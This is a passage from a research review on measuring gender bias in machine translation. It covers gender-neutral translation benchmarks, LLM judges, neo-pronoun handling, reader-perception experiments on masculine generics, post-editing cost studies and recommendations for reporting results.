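A system can also write a translation that doesn't reveal anyone's gender. *Pensioners* is conventionally translated into Italian as the masculine *i pensionati*, but a translator can write *le persone pensionate* ("retired people") instead. A program that relies on grammatical endings would count this phrase as feminine because the noun *persona* is feminine, even when it refers to a man. A measure of neutrality therefore has to distinguish a word's grammatical gender from the gender of the person it refers to.

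GeNTE, a test set introduced in *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023), has 1,500 English sentences from European Parliament debates with Italian translations. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) extended it to Spanish, German and Greek as mGeNTE. For each language, half of the sentences are gender-ambiguous and should be translated neutrally, while the other half state a gender that the translation should keep. Each sentence has a conventional translation and a neutral one written by a professional translator.

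Comparing a system's output with the neutral translation word by word would be unfair, because there are many ways to avoid gender. When three translators neutralised the same 200 sentences, all three solutions matched in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. Savoldi and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-4o, as a judge, following the method in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025). The judge lists every phrase that refers to people, labels each as masculine, feminine or neutral, and checks whether the source supports any gender expressed, then gives a verdict on the whole sentence. Piergentili and colleagues found that all five models they tested were more accurate when they labelled the phrases first.

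GPT-4o correctly judged 92% of 1,000 translations that people had labelled. A sentence counts as neutral only if every reference to a person in it is neutral. If a system neutralises 80% of references and its failures are independent, only 51% of sentences with three references will pass. A feminine share or a stereotype gap could be calculated from the judge's phrase labels, but not from the sentence score, which doesn't separate feminine failures from masculine ones.

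### What the 2025 tests found

Savoldi and colleagues tested five open language models released in 2024 on mGeNTE. Each model labelled the English sentence as gendered or neutral, then translated it. The models were good at labelling, with average scores between 0.88 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also reliably kept a stated gender, but often failed to write neutral translations. In many combinations of model and language, the model used gendered wording for more than half of the sentences it had labelled neutral. Larger models and models given instructions on how to avoid gender generally did better.

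A prompt can also make a model overuse neutral forms. *FairTranslate* (2025) tests translation from English into French with masculine, feminine and inclusive forms. Its original prompt led the models to make every sentence neutral, so the researchers added an instruction to use ordinary masculine or feminine forms where inclusive language wasn't called for. With that instruction, all the models did best on masculine sentences and worst on inclusive ones.

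Further training may help more than prompts. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) found that training on examples of inclusive Polish made translations more inclusive without reducing their general quality. Its results also suggest caution about automatic judges, because the judge scored translations more strictly than the human evaluator on a graded scale of inclusivity, and their scores correlated at only 0.52.

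### Why a count needs a third category

If a system translates every ambiguous sentence neutrally, feminine forms make up 0% of all its references, the same as for a system that makes everyone masculine, but the neutral system doesn't present any woman as a man. The share of feminine forms among gendered ones can't properly distinguish the two systems either, because it is undefined (0/0) for the neutral system, which produces no gendered forms. The table compares these systems with two that are neutral in 80% of cases, on a test with equal numbers of women's and men's jobs.

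| System | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral | Stereotype gap, all references | Stereotype gap, gendered references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always neutral | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | undefined |
| Neutral, otherwise masculine | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral, otherwise by stereotype | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20 | 100 |

The first three systems have the same feminine share and the same stereotype gap over all references, and differ only in their masculine and neutral shares. In the last system, neutral wording makes the gap look small, although every gendered translation follows the stereotype. Researchers therefore need to report all three shares, separately for women's and men's jobs. Cho and colleagues' index gives neutral translations a higher score, so it distinguishes the first two systems, but its single number can't replace the three shares.

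When the source states a gender, neutral wording can make women less visible. One mGeNTE sentence begins by saying that "we women" suffer most in war zones. For the neutral version, one German translator replaced *wir Frauen* ("we women") with *wir* ("we"). A system that always writes neutrally would do well on the ambiguous half of mGeNTE and fail the other half, where the source states a gender. A three-way count should therefore report the two kinds of input separately.

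### Pronouns beyond "he" and "she"

Neutral wording, which leaves gender out for everybody, also differs from visibly non-binary wording, which can include neo-pronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe" or "ey" that some people use for themselves). In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) tested how Google Translate, Bing and DeepL handled such pronouns before language models became common in translation services. They translated 164 English sentences into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian and had native speakers examine the results.

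The systems copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged in about 58% of cases. Copying can respect a person's choice, but it often produced nonsense. In German, "Olivia found eir ring" became a sentence about an *Eir-Ring*, as if "Eir" were a kind of ring. When the systems did translate "xe" or "ey", they used a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. The systems handled "they" better, choosing a neutral pronoun in 65% of the cases where they translated it as an existing singular pronoun in the target language.

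In a smaller test from Danish into English, the systems turned the neutral pronoun *hen* into "he" in about 72% of cases and never into "they". A count of only "he" and "she" would include these errors among the masculine forms but would not show that the source pronoun was neutral. It would also omit the copied pronouns.

Lauscher and colleagues also surveyed people who might be affected about how systems should treat their pronouns. The most popular answer was to translate them into a matching pronoun, but many preferred to copy or avoid them. For a German sentence about someone called Liam, some respondents repeated the name, others wrote *die Person*, and others used the neo-pronoun *dey*. Counting all three as "neutral" would hide choices that matter to the people concerned.

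### Do readers still picture a man?

One objection to neutral translation is that readers may take neutral words to mean men. Friederike Braun's finding that Turkish speakers tend to do this is the clearest support for the objection. The Hungarian adults in Farkas and Németh's survey also associated jobs with a gender, although Hungarian uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she".

If this happens with translations, a three-way count describes the text accurately but overestimates how visible women are to readers. Let $p_w$ and $p_n$ be the feminine and neutral shares, and let $q$ be the proportion of neutral references that readers picture as women. If readers take feminine forms to mean women and masculine forms to mean men, the share of people they picture as women is

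$$V = p_w + q\,p_n.$$

For a fully neutral system, $V = q$. If $q$ is 50%, the system makes women as visible as choosing between feminine and masculine forms by coin toss would. If $q$ is 20%, women are far less visible, but still more visible than under a complete masculine default.

Readers may also restore the stereotypes that the translation left out. If they picture 70% of people in women's jobs as women but only 10% of those in men's jobs, the gap is 60 points in their minds and zero in the text. The translation doesn't create or correct the gap in readers' minds.

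The Turkish finding may not apply to other languages. Turkish readers see neutral words constantly, but Italian readers who see *le persone pensionate* instead of the usual *i pensionati* may notice that the writer avoided the masculine. To estimate $q$, researchers therefore need to ask readers of each target language whom they pictured, for each job and each kind of neutral wording.

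## Which measure fits which harm?

A feminine share or a stereotype gap measures a text, but under-representation, stereotyping and worse service affect people. A measure fits a harm only if it is related to what readers think or what users have to do. Psychologists have studied whom readers think of, mostly without machine translation, and Savoldi and colleagues have timed people correcting a system's output.

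### Do masculine forms bring fewer women to mind?

A masculine generic is a masculine form meant to cover everyone, such as the German *Politiker* for politicians of any gender. A system with a strong masculine default fills its translations with such forms. If readers took them to include women, a low share of feminine forms would matter much less.

In 2001, the psychologists Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun tested this by asking 90 people to name three celebrities in each of four fields (sport, politics, television and music). Some participants read the masculine generic, and others read a form that explicitly includes women. Those who read the masculine generic named fewer women, by 0.59 standard deviations, but the size of the effect was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.04).

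Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, repeated the experiment in twelve labs. They told participants the survey was about media use and knowledge of celebrities. In the part that copied the original, 1,479 people named 12 celebrities each. They named an average of 2.5 women when the question used the masculine generic, 3.6 when it used the word pair *Politikerinnen und Politiker*, and 5.5 when it used *PolitikerInnen*, where the capital I signals that the word covers both genders. The masculine differed from the other two forms combined by 0.84 standard deviations, a larger effect than in 2001.

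Brohmer and colleagues also ran a longer version with 2,697 people, adding writers and actors as well as the newer gender star and a neutral wording. The table shows the sum of their averages for the six fields. Participants could name up to 18 people.

| Wording | Example | Women named by female participants | Women named by male participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine generic | *Politiker* | 4.8 | 3.0 |
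| Neutral | "people in politics" | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Word pair | *Politikerinnen und Politiker* | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Gender star | *Politiker\*innen* | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Capital I | *PolitikerInnen* | 9.3 | 6.9 |

The neutral row gives a first estimate of $q$, the proportion of neutral references that readers picture as women. It would be about 31% for female participants and 19% for male ones, so women were much less visible than men when the wording was neutral. But the task also measures how many famous women people can recall, and participants thought men were more prominent in every field except singing. A neutral word for nurses might produce a very different $q$.

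Some of the effect comes from people who took the wording literally. With the masculine generic, 12% of participants named no women at all, and with the capital I, 8% named only women. Most of these people said they had understood the question as asking only about men or only about women. When Brohmer and colleagues left them out, participants still thought of more women with the forms that mention women, but the difference between neutral wording and the masculine generic was no longer significant. For under-representation, though, the literal readers matter too, because someone who reads *Politiker* as "male politicians" doesn't think of the women it was meant to include.

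Other researchers have had people complete sentences, write stories or estimate how many women were at a congress. *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?*, a review of this research, concludes that masculine generics consistently make people think of men more often. One exception is *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun*, which describes two experiments with the Dutch *zijn* ("his"). Eye movements showed a male bias only among men reading sentences without a stereotype, and only in the earliest stages of reading. Participants' explicit judgments of the sentences showed no male bias. A frequency count gives masculine pronouns and masculine nouns the same weight, though they may affect readers differently.

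### Masculine generics in language models

Language models also produce masculine generics when they are not translating. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, gave six models French instructions on general topics that referred to no particular person. Masculine generics appeared in 27.6% of the answers when the instruction contained none, and in 78.6% when it contained one.

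Much of that difference depends on whether the answers mention people. In the first group, 69–76% of the answers that mentioned people had a masculine generic. Masculine generics rose from 54–59% of all nouns for people to 77–80%. So they were more common when the instruction contained a masculine noun, but the increase was much smaller than in the headline figures.

The models were not clearly worse than humans. In two sets of human-written answers, masculine generics made up 61% and 65% of the nouns for people, more than in any model's answers to the first kind of instruction. Inclusive forms, such as *il ou elle* ("he or she"), were below 1% for both models and humans. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025. Doyen and Todirascu did not test how readers understood the answers.

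Gygax and colleagues (2008) tested how readers understand masculine plurals. English speakers who read about a group of people followed stereotypes, taking beauticians to be women and politicians to be men. French and German speakers, whose languages put these words in the masculine plural, tended to assume that even beauticians were men. A masculine default may therefore affect readers in the same way as it affects the measures, making women less visible while weakening job stereotypes.

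### Do skewed patterns change beliefs and choices?

The clearest evidence on stereotyping comes from a study of image search results. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans image results for four jobs that few of them would know: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. Women made up 10% of the people pictured for some jobs and 50% for others. Participants then guessed whether someone in the job was more likely to be a man or a woman. They chose a woman 31% of the time for jobs where 10% of the people pictured were women, and 58% of the time where half were.

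Participants also had to hire either a man or a woman for each job. They were about 25 percentage points more likely to pick the woman if the pictures had been balanced. In two further experiments, the pictures for some jobs were 70% women, and participants then favoured women for those jobs.

Each participant saw both kinds of job, so the pictures contained something close to a stereotype gap. A 40-point difference in the pictures led to a 27-point difference in the guesses. This supports measuring the feminine share for each job, since that is what Vlasceanu and Amodio varied. But they chose unfamiliar jobs because people had no stereotypes about them. Most readers of a translation already know what a nurse is, so the effect on them may be much smaller. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a study of image search, cites a 2015 experiment by Kay in which search results shifted people's estimates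 of the gender balance in occupations by only about 7%.

Text may also have less influence than pictures. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had 423 Americans search Google. Two groups searched for 22 occupations per person, one looking for pictures and the other for descriptions in news articles. A control group searched for unrelated things. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the picture group's ratings were 0.06 higher than those of the other two groups. The text group differed from the control group by only 0.001.

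That result is not quite a fair test of whether gendered translations are harmless, because English descriptions often leave out a person's gender, which French or Greek translations rarely do. Among participants who found gendered descriptions, the average association was 0.35, compared with 0.41 for those who found gendered pictures. Guilbeault and colleagues give no matching figure for neutral descriptions, so it is unclear how much the gendered ones changed participants' minds.

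In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some used the language model Llama 3.3 with neutral instructions, and some used a version secretly instructed to suggest stereotypical jobs.

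| Help with the essay | Students | Essays recommending a stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 45% |
| Neutral model | 41 | 39% |
| Biased model | 42 | 71% |

None of the students who used the biased model reported noticing anything unusual. The result shows that a stereotype can pass from a system's output into a text that a person approves, which could also happen when someone edits a machine translation. It doesn't show that the students' beliefs changed, because they may have accepted a suggestion just to finish the task. The researchers had also told the model to be biased, so its suggestions were probably more biased than an ordinary system's.

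Students using the neutral model recommended male-dominated jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. The model's rate of stereotypical recommendations stayed low, at 39%, because students treated women like men, a pattern also seen in translation.

Two studies of job titles are closer to translation, because only the wording changed. Brohmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Vervecken and colleagues in which children read the names of stereotypically male jobs either as masculine generics or as masculine-feminine word pairs. Children who read the masculine generics named fewer women who did the jobs and thought women less likely to succeed in them, and the girls were less interested in the jobs. Using only the masculine form, which a frequency count would record as under-representation, also affected beliefs about who belongs in a job.

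Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), in *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?*, put randomly selected ads on a Spanish-language platform for technology jobs into gender-neutral language and tracked real applications. Those ads attracted more women, but only when few of the other ads that applicants considered had also changed. Perhaps the neutral ads worked by standing out. If so, a translation system that changed its wording everywhere would have little effect on where women apply, even if the share of feminine or neutral forms in its output rose sharply.

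None of these experiments used machine translations. Together, they make it plausible that a wide stereotype gap does harm, but they give no way to estimate how much harm a 40-point gap would do.

### What does correcting the gender cost?

The link between measure and harm is much more direct for quality-of-service harm, because researchers can watch people do the extra work, though few have. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi et al.) reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found only 24 that involved people in measuring bias. In 18 of those, the people only judged the output.

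Savoldi and colleagues recruited 88 people to correct Google Translate's Italian, Spanish and German translations of English sentences. Fourteen were Italian high-school students and the rest were professional translators. Each translation needed two corrected versions, one referring to women and one referring to men. A different participant made each version, so nobody saw the same translation twice. Every participant worked on equal numbers of feminine and masculine versions, fixed only essential errors and did not know the purpose of the study.

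The next table gives the totals for each sample of 250 sentences. The edit rate is roughly the number of changes per 100 words. The masculine edit rates for Spanish and German are calculated from the published differences.

| Editors and language | Source sentences | Time, feminine / masculine (h:min) | Edit rate, feminine / masculine | Sentences changed, feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
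| Professionals, Italian | Wikipedia, gender stated | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.2 / 5.2 | 142 / 83 |
| Professionals, Italian | TED talks, ambiguous "I" | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.1 / 3.2 | 226 / 58 |
| Professionals, Italian | Wikipedia, ambiguous | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.5 / 5.5 | 243 / 70 |
| Professionals, Spanish | Wikipedia, ambiguous | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.9 / 5.8 | 242 / 93 |
| Professionals, German | Wikipedia, ambiguous | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.6 / 2.5 | 228 / 40 |
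| Students, Italian | Wikipedia, ambiguous | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.2 / 1.8 | 242 / 38 |
| Average | | 2:27 / 1:08 | 12.7 / 4.0 | 221 / 64 |

The feminine versions took longer and needed more changes in all six samples. Savoldi and colleagues summarise the difference as twice the time and four times the edits, though the averages give 3.2 times for edits. The gap was smallest when the English stated the person's gender, but the feminine versions still took 36% longer. The students corrected little besides gender, so their figures come closest to isolating its effect. They changed 242 sentences to make the people women and 38 to make them men.

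The time gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. Sentences that needed no changes counted as zero seconds, although an editor has to read a sentence to know it is fine. Most of the unchanged sentences were in the masculine versions, so their totals leave out more reading time. The edit rates aren't affected.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the cost of the professional Italian corrections, for an average sample of 5,629 English words. In one common scheme, the price depends on how much the translator changes. The customer would then pay €202.63 for the feminine version, 14% more than the €177.30 for the masculine one. With a fixed price per word, both would cost €177.30, and the translator would not be paid for the extra work on the feminine version.

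The 14% difference in cost depends heavily on the scheme's price bands. The rate goes up at 10 changes per 100 words, and the feminine average was 10.9. If that average had been 9.9, the two versions would have cost the same, even though the difference in work would have been nearly as large.

### Did automatic scores predict the extra work?

For each sentence, Savoldi and colleagues compared the translation with a feminine and a masculine reference translation and calculated the difference in BLEU, the measure of matching wording used in MT-GenEval. To test whether this difference predicted the extra work, they correlated it with the difference in edits (−0.19) and the difference in time (−0.18). Negative correlations are expected, because a better translation should have a higher BLEU score and need less work. But a correlation of −0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation between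 sentences.

Savoldi and colleagues conclude that automatic measures of bias may not reliably reflect harm to users. Their conclusion is convincing for single sentences, but the scores might still rank whole systems correctly, because errors in single sentences can average out. The study could not test this because it used only Google Translate. It also did not test the feminine share or the stereotype gap.

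For gender-ambiguous input, a simple model connects both of those measures with the work of correcting. Suppose users translate texts about themselves, and a system uses feminine forms with frequency $f$ for their job. A woman then has to correct the gender with probability $1-f$ and a man with probability $f$. If women and men are equally common in every job, the average difference between them is

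$$(1-F) - F = 1 - 2F,$$

where $F$ is the overall feminine share. The stereotype gap shows how unevenly the work falls on people in different jobs.

If a system's feminine share is 60% in women's jobs and 2% in men's jobs, female nurses would have to correct 40% of their texts and female engineers 98%, while male nurses would correct 60% and male engineers 2%. With equal numbers of both kinds of job, women would correct 38 percentage points more of their texts than men. This average difference alone does not describe the quality of service, because a system that sorted everyone by stereotype would bring it to zero while making female engineers and male nurses correct every text.

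### Matching harms to measures

The table pairs each harm with the input and measure that suit it. "Stated" means gender-determined input. $\Delta G$ and $\Delta S$ are the scores that Stanovsky and colleagues introduced with WinoMT.

| Harm | Input | Measure | Reference distribution | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | Ambiguous | Feminine, masculine and neutral shares | Equal shares or the workforce | Which jobs and traits the women have |
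| Under-representation | Stated | Accuracy for women and for men, with $\Delta G$ | None, because the source settles the gender | What the system does when no gender is stated |
| Stereotyping | Ambiguous | Feminine share per job and stereotype gap | People's beliefs, used only to label the jobs | Stereotypes hidden by a masculine default |
| Stereotyping | Stated | $\Delta S$, with accuracy | None, but the jobs need labels | Stereotypes too weak to override the stated gender |
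| Quality-of-service harm | Both, separately | Time, edits and cost for feminine and masculine versions | None, because the two versions are compared with each other | Mistakes users miss, and users who want neither form |

The first row is the only one where the choice of equal shares or the workforce as the benchmark changes the conclusion. That row also has the best experimental evidence that wording affects what readers think, at least for masculine generics in German.

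### Harms that neither measure captures

An average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed among people. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports that one speech translation model chose the right gender for 77% of feminine words in Italian and 94% of masculine ones. If 100 women each gave a talk with ten feminine words, a 23% error rate could mean that the model misgendered nearly all of them in a sentence or two, or 23 of them throughout. The second case is arguably much worse for those 23 women, but the accuracy is the same. Counting errors per person as well as per word would distinguish the two.

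A translation with no gender errors can still change how the writer comes across. *You Sound Just Like Your Father* (Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari, 2020) examined translations by Bing, DeepL and Google of texts by a demographically varied group of writers in five languages. The translations "sounded" older and more male than the originals. A woman's restaurant review could lose her style even if no word in it refers to her gender, and a frequency count would miss the change. Style is also difficult to judge, because the judgment relies on average differences between how women and men write, and many individuals don't fit the average.

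A translation may also affect people who never read it. Pikuliak and colleagues point out that developers may train other AI systems on translated text, and those systems could learn biases that were not in the original language. An editing study like the one by Savoldi and colleagues would not detect this, because nobody corrects the text.

### How to report the results

A report on a system's gender bias should begin by stating the harm, for example, "We measured whether the system makes women less visible to readers of French news." Readers then know what to look for in the numbers, and the researchers are committed to saying who is affected, as Blodgett and colleagues have asked. Researchers concerned about quality of service would need editors as well as a script.

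The harm being measured determines which kind of input to use, and a report that covers both kinds needs separate results for each. Researchers should also choose the reference distribution and the job labels before they see any translations. Otherwise they could pick the ones that make a system look good or bad.

The feminine, masculine and neutral shares for every occupation come next, along with the number of sentences. Other people can use these to regroup the jobs, correct a label or compare the shares with another country's workforce. The shares also need a measure of uncertainty. If 11 of 22 sentences about bakers are feminine, the share is 50%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 69%. If none of the 22 is feminine, the true share could still be as high as 15%.

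Studies should report both the overall feminine share and the stereotype gap, as Pikuliak and colleagues do with their two scores for GEST. Both measures need intervals that account for the similarity between translations of the same job. Suppose a test has 30 women's jobs and 30 men's jobs, with 22 sentences each, and the feminine shares are 60% and 10%. Treating all 1,320 sentences as independent gives a gap of 50 points, plus or minus 4. But if the system always uses the same gender for a given job, the extra sentences add no information, and the margin is about 21 points. Estimating the interval by drawing whole jobs at random, instead of single sentences, avoids this mistake.

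Finally, somebody who knows both languages should read a random sample of the translations. A reader can notice that "professor" was translated as "teacher", that the translation left out a person, or that the script counted a police force as a woman. The sample has to be fairly large to catch rare problems. If a fault affects 1% of translations, reading 100 gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and reading 300 gives a 95% chance.
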